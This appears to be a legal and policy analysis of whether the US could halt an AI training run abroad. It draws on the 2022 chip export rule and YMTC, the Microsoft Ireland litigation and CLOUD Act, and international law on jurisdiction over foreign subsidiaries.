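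Companies reacted within days. Three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began or prepared to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of memory chips. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* attributes this to unnamed sources. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, told its American employees to stop developing components and machinery, according to TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*. Mezha.Media reports that the Dutch company ASML also suspended its American employees' work.

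Later that month, YMTC asked Americans in core technical positions to leave. The Financial Times first reported the request, citing four people close to the company, but could not establish how many employees were affected (Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022)). Some of those who left had reportedly been key to YMTC's advances in memory chips (Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company*). Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* repeats a quotation from a person close to the matter, who called the resignations the right move for "employees' personal risk".

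The rule could also affect senior management. Jeong, in *What about US export controls... "At least 43 Americans hold executive positions"*, cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies. Cao reports in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several executives had worked in the American chip industry and gained US citizenship before returning to China. YMTC's chief executive, Simon Yang, who held a US passport, stepped down just before the rule came out. According to Fudzilla, two people told the Financial Times that growing pressure from Washington had prompted his departure.

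These reports are good evidence that Americans will stop work quickly when they face personal liability, but weaker evidence that their departure stops a plant. Commerce restricted equipment sales to Chinese plants at the same time and put YMTC on a list that limited its access to American technology. Bloomberg could not determine which measure had led the suppliers to withdraw, and one of its sources expected YMTC to keep some production lines running on stockpiled components. By 2025, YMTC was making memory chips with more than 250 layers, about twice the rule's threshold of 128.

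Some companies may also have removed Americans from work that the rule allowed. Commerce's older ban on supporting foreign weapons programs covers any "contract, service, or employment" that a US person knows may help those programs. The part about chip plants covers only people who authorize or deliver shipments, or who service equipment. Commerce had to explain this after companies asked whether the broader wording also applied to chip plants. A halt rule with uncertain limits might likewise lead Americans to leave hospital services and other inference work that the president wanted to continue.

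### How the export rule has changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule in October 2023 after companies complained that it was too broad. It replaced nine overlapping paragraphs with three and stated more clearly that the restrictions depend on what the American knows. It also extended the restrictions beyond China and Macau to other countries under US arms embargoes, but excluded assembly, testing and packaging that do not make a chip more advanced.

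The most important change was an exclusion for Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries, as long as no company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country, such as China, holds a majority stake. An American employed by ASML could do work that would need a license if she did it for YMTC. Commerce wanted to give allied companies less reason to avoid hiring Americans. A rule halting AI training at an American developer's foreign site would restrict the kind of employee this exclusion protects.

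Later amendments, most recently in January 2025, kept the basic design. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* now covers Chinese-owned plants where advanced chip production occurs and excludes administrative and clerical work. Commerce can also notify particular people that they need a license because an activity could support a weapons program. It can do this orally, with written notice to follow within two working days. A halt rule could include a similar procedure to bind named engineers quickly and make it hard for them to claim ignorance later.

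Commerce issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent statute that does not require the president to declare an emergency, so the rule is not a precedent for what IEEPA allows. But the Act's maximum criminal penalties, which CustomsMobile reproduces, are the same as IEEPA's, so the reaction at YMTC is a reasonable guide to how American staff might respond to an IEEPA order.

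### Giving up citizenship and hiring replacements

An engineer could avoid a rule for US persons by giving up that status. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, reported that the export rule might force hundreds of executives to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the founders of two Chinese equipment companies, AMEC and ACM Research, were US persons. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, eventually gave up his American citizenship, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese.

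Renouncing citizenship is probably too slow to save a training run that is already under way. A citizen normally has to appear before an American consular officer abroad, and the process can take months. She may owe additional tax, could lose the right to live in the United States, and would remain liable for anything she did while still a citizen. The founder of a large company may decide that renouncing is worth it, but an engineer on a two-year posting would find it much easier to change jobs.

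The company could also replace its Americans. A week after the 2022 rule, YMTC was still recruiting graduates and offering them homes at 40 percent below market value, Yole Group reports. New graduates can't quickly replace engineers who have run large training jobs, but experienced Canadians or Indians could. According to one comment Commerce received, no American ally had imposed a similar restriction on its own citizens. Unless allied governments joined a halt, their engineers could legally take over the work.

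Companies would have the best chance of avoiding such a rule if they prepared for it. A developer that feared a halt order could staff its Gulf site entirely with foreigners, store the code and keys there, and let the local subsidiary approve its own runs. If it did this for ordinary business reasons before any order existed, prosecutors would struggle to call it facilitation. A ban on American help would then barely affect the site, and the government would have to rely on the parent's power to control its subsidiary.

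## What did the Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act settle?

Between 2013 and 2018, American courts considered whether ordering a company to operate machines in another country remotely applies US law abroad. The government wanted emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and could copy from its US offices. The Supreme Court heard the case but never decided it, because Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control wherever it is stored. The act does not mention stopping a computation, but both sides' arguments about the emails would come up again if the government ordered engineers in California to cancel a computing job in Norway.

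### A warrant for emails in Dublin

On December 4, 2013, James Francis, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails after finding probable cause that someone was using the account for drug trafficking. He acted under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when service providers may disclose customers' messages. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires the government to get a warrant before it can demand the contents of emails up to 180 days old.

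Agents served the warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. The company handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but found that the emails were stored only in Dublin. Its software had moved the account there based on the country the customer chose at sign-up, and Microsoft did not check that choice. A wholly owned subsidiary ran the Dublin data center, but staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could retrieve the emails with a database program. Microsoft asked Francis to quash (cancel) the part of the warrant that covered the emails.

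Francis refused in April 2014. Although the law used the word "warrant", he thought this one worked like a subpoena, an order to produce documents, because the company would find and deliver the emails itself. Courts had long held that a subpoena covers any documents its recipient controls, wherever they are stored. In *Marc Rich & Co. v. United States* (1983), for example, an appeals court had made a Swiss commodities trader produce business records from abroad. Francis added that no American agent would go to Ireland and no Microsoft employee would need to be there. Chief Judge Loretta Preska upheld his ruling in July. Microsoft and the government then agreed to a finding of contempt against the company so that it could appeal.

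### The appeals court looks for the statute's focus

In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the rulings. The government had conceded that the warrant provisions did not apply abroad, so the case depended on the focus test. Judge Susan Carney concluded that the provisions focused on protecting the privacy of users' messages, with disclosure to the government as an exception. In her view, the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, because Microsoft would access the emails there on the government's behalf. Neither the customer's nationality, which nobody had established, nor the location of Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond mattered.

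Carney also thought Congress had chosen the word "warrant" deliberately. American officers normally cannot carry out a search warrant in another country, and she saw no sign that Congress had wanted to drop that limit. She distinguished *Marc Rich* because the Swiss trader was producing its own records, whereas Microsoft was holding someone else's messages.

That distinction would matter for AI, because a cloud company that holds a developer's checkpoint is a caretaker, as Microsoft was, while a developer that keeps its checkpoint on its own machines is closer to the Swiss trader.

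### Storage in Ireland or disclosure in the United States?

The government asked the full U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit to rehear the case. Three judges recused themselves, and the other eight split four to four in *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017), which left Carney's decision in place.

Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, gave the government's position in its simplest form. He wrote that privacy is "a value or a state of mind", so it has no location that a court could use to decide the case. The warrant required Microsoft to deliver information in the United States, which it could do by typing at a terminal in Redmond. On this reasoning, a company can deliver in the United States anything it can access from there.

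Judge José Cabranes added that Microsoft already lawfully possessed the emails and would disclose them in the United States. He also objected that a criminal living in the United States could put emails beyond the reach of a warrant by claiming to live abroad when opening the account.

Carney answered that even data in the cloud is stored somewhere, in this case on disks in Ireland. Microsoft would have to access those disks before it could disclose anything, and in her view the invasion of privacy would happen at that earlier step. Her strongest point was that no demand would ever count as foreign under the dissenters' test, because the American government always receives the data in the United States. Even an Irish company might have to hand over an Irish citizen's emails stored in Ireland, in breach of Irish law, if it could retrieve them through a branch office in the United States.

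The dissenters described Microsoft's work more realistically, since its staff would do all of it at desks in America. But Carney identified a problem that grows as companies control more machines remotely. If all that matters is where the employees work, the presumption against extraterritoriality hardly limits what the government can order a technology company to do.

Judges on both sides also worried about how other governments would use the same rule. If the US government can order Microsoft in Redmond to hand over data stored in Dublin, another government can try to order an American company's local office to hand over data stored in Texas.

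### Google's moving files

Ten days after the Second Circuit's split, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in a case involving Google. *In re Search Warrant No. 16-960-M-01 to Google* (Rueter, 2017) concerned two warrants, one in a fraud case and one about stolen trade secrets. The suspects lived in the United States, and the suspected crimes had taken place there.

Google's storage made Carney's approach difficult to apply. Its network broke some files into pieces, kept the pieces in different countries, and moved them automatically to improve performance. Data could move to another country between the day officials applied for a warrant and the day they served it. Google said it could not always determine where a customer's data was at a given moment. The only employees allowed to retrieve data for the authorities worked in the United States, so no foreign government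 could have obtained it from Google staff in its own country.

Rueter accepted for the sake of argument that the law focused on privacy, but concluded that the invasion of privacy would happen in Pennsylvania. He reasoned that copying a file is not a seizure, because the owner can still use the original. The Supreme Court had held in an earlier case that a police officer did not seize a stereo by writing down its serial numbers. Li, on a New York University law blog, quotes Rueter's conclusion that the search would occur only when FBI agents read the copies in Pennsylvania.

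In 2016, Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with Carney's result but called the Dublin case "very close." He suggested that a case like Google's, in which the government wanted an American resident's emails from an American company, might come out differently. A district judge upheld the Google ruling in August 2017, as Homan recounts in *Warrants for Data Stored Abroad Do Not Constitute Unlawful Extraterritorial Applications*.

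### The Supreme Court hears the case and Congress ends it

When the Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case on February 27, 2018, the government could tell the justices that more than half a dozen district courts had considered the question and all had agreed with it. According to *Recap* (Woods 2018), the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, defended the disclosure argument by comparing it to collecting a fine. He argued that a court can order someone whose savings are all abroad to bring the money home and pay, and nobody thinks the court has applied American law to the foreign bank.

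Justice Ginsburg asked Microsoft's lawyer, Joshua Rosenkranz, what would physically happen in Ireland. He replied that someone in Washington State would enter a command, which would travel by cable under the Atlantic. In Dublin, a disk would spin up, and a computer would find the emails, copy them and send them back without anyone in Ireland taking part.

Chief Justice Roberts asked whether Microsoft could store everything abroad and advertise that American investigators couldn't get it. Rosenkranz said the company would never do this, because it keeps data near users to make its services faster. He also argued that investigators could request evidence through mutual legal assistance treaties, under which governments carry out searches for one another. Ireland had told the appeals court that it would consider such a request quickly. But the process can be slow, and many countries have no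 such treaty with the United States.

Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor wondered why the Court should decide the case at all when a bill on the subject was already before Congress. Its sponsors had introduced that bill, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), on February 6. Congress attached it to a large spending law, which President Trump signed on March 23.

The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails under the new law, and both sides told the Supreme Court that it had replaced the old one. Because no live dispute remained, the U.S. Supreme Court (2018) vacated the Second Circuit's judgment on April 17. SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* notes that the lower courts also had to vacate the contempt finding and the refusal to quash the old warrant, then dismiss the case as moot.

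The litigation therefore left no binding answer on where a remotely controlled act takes place. A developer can quote Carney's reasoning, and the government can quote Jacobs's or Rueter's, but a court ruling on a halt order would not have to follow any of them.

### Control instead of location

The CLOUD Act's main rule is section 2713 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose a customer's communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the material is "within or outside of the United States".

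That sentence expressly applies the statute to data abroad, which satisfies the first step of the *RJR Nabisco* test, so a court no longer needs the focus test to decide whether a warrant covers emails in Dublin. The government still has to meet the older law's requirements, including probable cause when it needs a warrant, and an American court still needs jurisdiction over the provider.

Congress did not define "control," but courts have interpreted the term in disputes over evidence in ordinary lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Washington State, held in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) that a company controls documents if it has a legal right to obtain them on demand. The Second Circuit has also treated the practical ability to get documents as control. Microsoft would probably have met both tests for the emails in Dublin, because it owned the subsidiary outright and its staff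 could retrieve them.

The difference could matter at a joint venture. Suppose an American company owns 30 percent of a venture and has a login that lets it read the venture's files, but its contract forbids it to copy them. The company has the practical ability to obtain the files but no legal right to copy them. A prosecutor would prefer to bring the case in New York, where federal courts treat practical ability as control.

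### When foreign law forbids disclosure

Another country's law may prohibit a provider from complying with an American demand. In the European Union, for example, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation says that a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The CLOUD Act gives providers a way to raise such a conflict, but only in narrow circumstances.

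Under section 2703(h), a provider has 14 days to ask the court to quash or modify a demand for the contents of communications. To do so, it must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act and gives providers a similar right to object under its own law.

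Even then, the judge may grant the request only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law and that the interests of justice favor the provider. The judge weighs, among other things, the American and foreign governments' interests, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's links to the United States, how important the evidence is, and whether investigators could get it another way. Lawyers call this a comity analysis, where comity means the respect courts show to other countries' laws.

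Few countries qualify. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The United States opened negotiations with Canada in 2022 and resumed talks with the European Union in 2023. A provider cannot use section 2703(h) if the conflict is with the law of a country that has no agreement, such as the UAE. It can still ask a court for the more general comity analysis used before 2018, which the CLOUD Act preserved.

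The agreements are mainly meant to let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other side's providers in serious criminal cases, instead of waiting for a treaty request. For example, British police can order an American company to produce a British suspect's messages, and American law no longer prevents the company from complying. The partner government may not use these orders to target Americans or people in the United States. The agreements concern access to data, so they would not help either government stop a training run in the other's territory.

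Section 2703(h) would give an American AI developer little help in any case, because the customer has to be foreign. A Delaware company's checkpoint would not qualify even if its cloud provider kept it in London, though a British subsidiary's might.

### What a warrant could obtain from a training cluster

If OpenAI trained a model on chips it rented from Microsoft at Narvik, Microsoft would be the provider and OpenAI its customer. The 1986 definition of a remote computing service, which the Second Circuit quotes, covers offering the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic network, and that includes renting out chips.

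The model's weights may be covered too. The law's rules on stored content extend to material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent to the provider. OpenAI would send training data and code to Narvik, which the machines there would process into weights. OpenAI could object that a 1986 law about communications was not meant to cover trained models. The government could reply that section 2713 also covers any "other information pertaining to a customer", though the lower standard for obtaining ordinary account records might not be enough for something so valuable. No court has ruled on this.

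Microsoft's own logs would be easier to get. They might show when OpenAI's job started, how many chips it used and how long it ran. Officials can get a court order for records other than content by presenting specific facts that show reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They could then use the logs to estimate whether a run had crossed a legal threshold. A job using 100,000 chips, each performing 2 × 10^15 operations per second, would pass 10^27 operations after about 58 days.

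The rule would be harder to apply to Nscale, which owns the chips. Nscale is British, so an American court would first need jurisdiction over it. Nscale might also argue that leasing a whole building to one tenant under a negotiated contract is not a service to the public.

Section 2713 probably does not cover the weights and training logs of a developer that trains on its own machines. A company like OpenAI may be a provider with respect to its users' conversations, because its chatbot is a service to the public, but its weights are its own property rather than a customer's records. To get the weights or logs, the government would instead have to use a grand jury subpoena, as it did with the Swiss trader in *Marc Rich*, or a separate power to demand information, such as section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

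If OpenAI encrypted its checkpoints and kept the keys, Microsoft could comply with a warrant by handing over files the government couldn't read. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store.

Officials would also need a crime to investigate. Training a large model is not a crime, so fear of what a model might do would not justify a warrant. If the president had already issued a valid halt order under IEEPA, willfully defying it would be a crime, and investigators could seek the logs to prove that the run had continued. The CLOUD Act would then help enforce the IEEPA order.

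Section 2702(b)(8) also permits a cloud provider to voluntarily give the government a customer's content if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Carney pointed out in the Second Circuit's 2017 order that this bypasses the warrant procedure. A provider that found evidence of an imminent AI-enabled attack in a customer's files might disclose it this way. But officials could not force a company to do so under this section, because it only permits disclosure.

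### From copying a file to stopping a machine

Section 2713 can require providers to preserve, back up or disclose data, but not to halt a training run. Disclosure gives officials a copy of a checkpoint, while the developer keeps the original and can continue training. A demand to preserve data would stop Microsoft from deleting an old checkpoint, but would not stop OpenAI from using it.

The government could still use the disclosure argument to defend an order to halt training under another law. Rosenkranz described retrieving emails from Dublin as something done by a command typed in the United States, without help from local staff, and canceling a training job at Narvik would look much the same. If an act takes place where the person typing the command is, the order is domestic.

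But Rueter's reasoning in the Google case works against the government here. He found no seizure abroad because copying the data did not interfere with the customer's use of it. A halt order would be meant to take away the developer's use of machines in Norway, perhaps for months, and someone there might lose rent or have idle staff as a result. A judge who thought the Google warrants were domestic could consistently decide that a halt order was not domestic.

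Carney's objection is also stronger for an order to halt training than it was for emails, because AI companies run much of their foreign computing from the United States. The plaintiffs' theory in *Nestlé* had a similar problem, although typing a command to cancel a training run is a more specific act than approving a budget.

The CLOUD Act is more useful as a model for Congress than as a precedent for a president. With one sentence, Congress made a five-year argument about the location of data irrelevant. A statute on training could copy the design:

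> A company that controls a training run shall stop it when the commerce secretary so orders, regardless of whether the computing equipment is within or outside the United States.

This would clearly cover a developer that owned a foreign branch, as in case 1, or launched jobs from California on rented machines, as in case 4. It would also cover a parent that could cancel a wholly owned subsidiary's jobs, as in case 2. A 30 percent shareholder in a joint venture would be covered only if it could cancel the venture's runs, so the drafters would have to decide whether that means a legal right to stop a run or the practical ability to do so. Leaving that decision to judges, as Congress did in 2018, would invite months of litigation, during which the run might finish.

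Congress could pass such a law quickly, since the CLOUD Act took less than seven weeks. But technology companies, including Microsoft, supported that act because it gave them clear rules and a way to raise conflicts with foreign law. They would be unlikely to support a power to shut down their most valuable projects.

### Microsoft before the French Senate

European governments took the CLOUD Act as a warning that American companies could not keep data stored in Europe from the US government. On June 10, 2025, Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. Senator Dany Wattebled asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to the US government without France's explicit agreement. Carniaux said he could not, but that it had never happened. He said Microsoft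 challenges demands it considers unfounded and asks the authorities to approach the customer directly.

His answer described the law accurately, and it became a standard quotation in European arguments for "digital sovereignty", the idea that governments should depend less on foreign technology companies. Six days later, Microsoft announced new cloud services for European customers, including one in which staff living in Europe would control remote access to the systems. Amazon went further in January 2026 by opening a separate European cloud in the German state of Brandenburg, with its own German companies and staff who live in the European Union.

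Such arrangements may not defeat a warrant. If Amazon in Seattle can legally require its German subsidiary to hand over data, it arguably still controls the data under section 2713. The arrangements could matter more for a halt order, because if only staff in Germany can operate the machines, an engineer in the United States cannot cancel a training run.

Europeans also fear orders that make an American company cut off a service. That fear grew in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after President Trump imposed sanctions on him under IEEPA. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In October, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source alternative.

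Microsoft had tried to address this fear before the Senate hearing. In April 2025, its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. He said Microsoft would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and arrange for European partners to keep services running if it lost. An order to stop one customer's training run at Sines would be much narrower than the shutdown Smith had in mind. But Microsoft would have a commercial reason to challenge it and, depending on the wording, a contractual one. The host government would probably expect it to try.

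## Does international law allow the United States to command a foreign subsidiary?

If a US president ordered a Norwegian company to stop a training run at Narvik, Norway could object that the United States had no right to give the order, even if American statutes authorized it. International law limits both what conduct a state may regulate and where its officials may enforce its rules. A state can regulate much that happens abroad, but only if it has a recognized connection to the person or conduct.

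That connection is easy to find when an order addresses a Delaware company, an American engineer in Abu Dhabi or anyone working in California, but much harder when it addresses a Norwegian subsidiary that trains a model with its own staff on its own chips. American officials have long treated American ownership as enough, most notably in the Cuba and Iran sanctions. European governments generally look to where the company is incorporated.

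### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Most of the law here is customary, meaning that it comes from what states regularly do in the belief that the law requires or allows it. In an early case, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing Turkish sailors, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. In 1927, an international court upheld Turkey's right to do so, but only on its president's casting vote. The majority reasoned that states may regulate conduct abroad unless a rule forbids it. Lawyers now usually expect a state to identify a legal basis for doing so.

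Section 402 of the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* lists the main grounds for jurisdiction. The American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors, adopted this non-binding summary of existing law in 1986. Meessen (1988), a German professor who was one of six foreign advisers on the project, points out in *Conflicts of Jurisdiction Under the New Restatement* that the Restatement's account of international law needs acceptance outside the United States too.

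Under section 402, a state may regulate:

- conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory
- what its nationals do, at home or abroad
- conduct abroad that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect on its territory
- certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against its security or a few other state interests

Any state may also punish a few crimes of worldwide concern, such as piracy and genocide, but training a model is not one of them.

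Two states can have grounds to regulate the same activity. When a Delaware company runs a branch at Narvik, as in case 1, Norway can rely on territory and the United States on nationality. In case 4, where engineers in California control rented machines, the United States can rely on both grounds. The wholly owned subsidiary in case 2 and the joint venture in case 3 are harder cases, because the United States can rely on nationality only if the company itself counts as American.

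### How a company gets its nationality

The leading case is *Barcelona Traction* (International Court of Justice 1970), which concerned a company that supplied electricity in Spain but was incorporated in Canada. After a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who it said owned 88 percent of the shares. The court ruled that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. Under the traditional rule, a company belongs to the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada.

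The judges worried that letting shareholders' governments bring claims would cause confusion, because investors from many countries hold shares in international companies and often sell them. They also saw no fair way to distinguish an owner of 1 percent from an owner of 90 percent.

Even complete ownership does not change the result, according to the International Court of Justice's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007). Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) had expelled Diallo, a Guinean businessman. Guinea argued that he was the sole manager and owner of two companies there and virtually indistinguishable from them. The court held that the companies had their own legal personality under Congolese law, so only their state of nationality could protect them. In its *Judgment* (2007), it rejected Guinea's claim on the companies' behalf by 14 votes to one. Guinea could still pursue violations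 of Diallo's own rights, including his rights as a shareholder.

Both cases concerned diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim for harm to one of its nationals. Neither decided which states may give a company orders. A host government can argue that the same nationality test should apply to protection and command, since it would be odd for the United States to command a Norwegian subsidiary when it could not bring a claim for that company as an American national. The US government can answer that overlapping commands are common, since a citizen of two countries may have to obey both, and that a company with one American parent does not raise the problem of shareholders scattered across many countries. That answer is reasonable, but the United States would still need a legal basis for its command, and neither case provides one.

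The U.S. Supreme Court also looked to incorporation when it interpreted a commercial treaty with Japan in *Sumitomo Shoji America, Inc. v. Avagliano* (1982). Employees of Sumitomo Shoji America, a wholly owned subsidiary of a Japanese trading company, sued it for discrimination under Title VII. The subsidiary relied on a treaty clause that let Japanese companies in the United States choose their own executives. The justices held unanimously that the subsidiary was an American company because it was incorporated in New York. *Japanese Corporations and American Civil Rights Laws* explains that the subsidiary therefore could not use the treaty as a defense against civil rights law.

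A Norwegian subsidiary in Narvik could argue that having an American parent should not make it American, just as the New York company's Japanese parent did not make that company Japanese. But the justices were interpreting the treaty's definition of a company, not customary law. The United States could also regulate Sumitomo's conduct in New York, whoever owned the company, because it happened on American territory.

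### Europe's objections to control as a ground

In the same month as the *Sumitomo* decision, the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies (Cogswell, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*). An American-owned Dutch company now needed the US government's permission to sell the Soviets equipment it had made in the Netherlands, even if it used no American technology. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, sent the State Department the fullest legal reply that August, *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982).

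The Community first argued that the controls violated the principle of territory, because they regulated what European companies did in Europe. It then cited *Barcelona Traction* to show that American ownership did not make those companies American. It acknowledged that the case was about diplomatic protection but thought it reflected a general principle.

The controls also applied to European companies with no American owners if their products relied on American technology or parts. The Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality. It cited decisions from Hong Kong and Antwerp holding that American jurisdiction over American goods ends once they are unloaded in another country. By the same argument, Nvidia's American chip designs would not entitle the United States to command the Norwegian company that owns the chips in Narvik.

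Some European companies had agreed in their licensing contracts to obey American export rules. The Community called this a misuse of freedom of contract. A company can accept obligations for itself, but it cannot give up its home state's right to object to foreign regulation on that state's territory. The Community noted that Congress had itself passed a law against American companies joining foreign boycotts, because it did not want other governments to use those companies for their own foreign policy.

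The Community also rejected the remaining two grounds. The administration had not relied on protecting the state, since it issued the rules under its foreign policy powers rather than its national security powers. Selling equipment for a Siberian pipeline had no direct, foreseeable and substantial effect in the United States that was part of a crime or civil wrong there.

The District Court of The Hague reached a similar conclusion that September, holding in a contract case that the controls violated international law.

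### Control, security and consent

The American case rests on control, security and consent. The argument from control is that a parent chooses its subsidiary's directors, receives its profits and often supplies its technology. If only the place of incorporation mattered, an American company could avoid an embargo by setting up a subsidiary abroad.

*Barcelona Traction* gives this argument some support. The judges accepted that courts may sometimes disregard a company's separate identity, for instance to stop fraud or the evasion of legal obligations. They also noted that governments had done so with enemy-owned companies during the world wars. The evasion exception would fit well if an AI developer moved a forbidden run to a new Norwegian subsidiary the day after a halt order, but it would not fit a subsidiary that had operated its data center for years.

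The security argument was that the pipeline would make Western Europe more dependent on the Soviet Union. The concern was plausible but gave weak legal support to rules that officials had formally based on foreign policy. A president could avoid this mistake by declaring the security threat in the halt order itself, which IEEPA requires anyway.

The argument from consent is that nobody has to buy American technology, and a company that accepts it on conditions should honor them. A chip buyer in the Gulf might agree to suspend training whenever the Commerce Department asked. If it broke that promise, the seller could sue or refuse to supply more chips. On the European view, the promise would still not give the United States jurisdiction over the buyer. Consent from the host government would be different, because the order would infringe the host state's authority.

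Meessen thinks a product's origin can justify some export controls. In his example, terrorists obtain missiles and use them to shoot down planes of the country that made the missiles, and no government could be expected to ignore where its missiles went. That reasoning supports controls on who receives a dangerous product better than it supports a lasting right to command everyone who uses one. Meessen also wanted to limit such controls based on factors such as whether the product was military.

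European practice has been less consistent than the 1982 comments suggest. Kevin Li's *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2022) notes that the European Union did not protest when the United States extended its Iran sanctions to foreign subsidiaries in 2012, but did object in 2018, when Washington restored the same sanctions after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Li attributes the change mainly to policy. In 2012, both sides were putting pressure on Iran, but by 2018, European companies had begun investing there again.

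CWT, a Dutch travel company, became majority American-owned in 2006. The US Treasury accused it of helping people travel to Cuba, although the company did most of that business outside the United States. In 2014, CWT agreed to pay almost $6 million. European governments opposed the Cuba embargo, so politics does not explain why neither the Netherlands nor France, where CWT had its headquarters, protested.

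The European Union does not claim the same power. Its sanctions cover companies incorporated in a member state and their foreign branches, but not their foreign subsidiaries, except where a parent uses a subsidiary to get around the rules. Li concludes that the legal status of jurisdiction based on control is unresolved, which seems right. Europe's silence makes it harder to argue that customary international law clearly forbids the American practice, but a government may stay silent for reasons other than thinking the practice lawful.

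### What the Restatements allow

Section 414 of the Restatement (Third) lets a state regulate the foreign branches of its own companies for limited purposes. A state may not ordinarily regulate a company organized under foreign law just because the state's nationals own or control it, but there are exceptions. For example, the state may direct the parent company on matters such as group accounts, disclosure to investors and consolidated tax returns.

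In exceptional cases, the state may also give other orders to the parent or the subsidiary. Whether it may do so depends partly on whether the order is essential to a program that serves a major national interest, whether the program can work only if it covers foreign subsidiaries, and how far the order conflicts with the host country's law or policy. The state needs a stronger justification to order the subsidiary directly than to order the parent.

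A halt order could meet the first two conditions if the danger were real. Stopping a dangerous training run is a major national interest, and if the order left out subsidiaries, the company might just move the run to one of them. Conflict with the host country would be the main obstacle, especially if its government had helped to pay for the site.

Section 403 also requires regulation to be reasonable when another state has a connection to the activity. The factors include where the activity takes place, how important the regulation is, how widely other countries accept the need for it, and what the people affected could justifiably expect. If two states' rules conflict, the state with the clearly weaker interest should defer to the other. For a training run at a Norwegian subsidiary, most of these factors would favor Norway unless the United States could show a serious danger. Evidence that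 other governments also wanted to stop such runs would help the American case considerably.

The Restatement (Fourth), published in 2018, has no separate section on subsidiaries. Section 407 allows a state to make rules if it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, usually through territory, nationality or another established ground. American lawyers could argue that complete ownership of a subsidiary is such a connection. Norwegian lawyers could reply that the judges in *Barcelona Traction* found no generally accepted test of "genuine connection" between a company and a state.

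In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) regrets that the new Restatement does not define the term further, and asks whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank is enough. An AI subsidiary might raise a similar question if its cluster in Narvik checked passwords on a server in California. The United States could plausibly regulate the server, but the server's location is a weak basis for commanding the whole cluster.

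The new Restatement also treats reasonableness as a guide to interpreting American statutes, not as a rule of customary law. Ryngaert agrees that too few states have followed such a rule to make it custom, but he argues that broader principles still restrain states, including proportionality and the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. He warns that American judges interpreting American statutes may give more weight to American interests. Norway could still consider a halt order unlawful even if those judges found it reasonable.

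### Ordering the parent instead

The United States could avoid some of these objections by ordering the Delaware parent to stop its subsidiary's training. The parent is an American national in American territory, so the United States has two accepted grounds for jurisdiction over it.

Li doubts that this should settle the matter. He compares the Iran rule for foreign subsidiaries with an imaginary rule that penalizes American parents whenever their subsidiaries deal with Iran. Under either rule, the parent pays the civil penalty and would tell its subsidiaries to stop dealing with Iran, so the effect would be the same. Li therefore thinks lawyers should judge the two rules alike, considering all the circumstances, and finds support for this in the commentary on section 414.

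An order to the parent can differ from an order to the subsidiary in substance, not only in wording, if it demands only what the parent can do from the United States. The government could require the parent to revoke its Norwegian subsidiary's access to code, withdraw its engineers and withhold new checkpoints. Norway would have little basis to object, even if the training run then failed. If the parent also had to make the subsidiary's directors shut down machines in Norway, Norway could reasonably treat the order as a command to the subsidiary.

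### Is a dangerous training run different from an embargo?

The 1982 comments dealt with trade in pipeline equipment, which posed no immediate physical danger to Americans. If US officials believed that a model in training could attack American power grids, they could make a stronger case for jurisdiction based on protection of the state and on effects within the United States.

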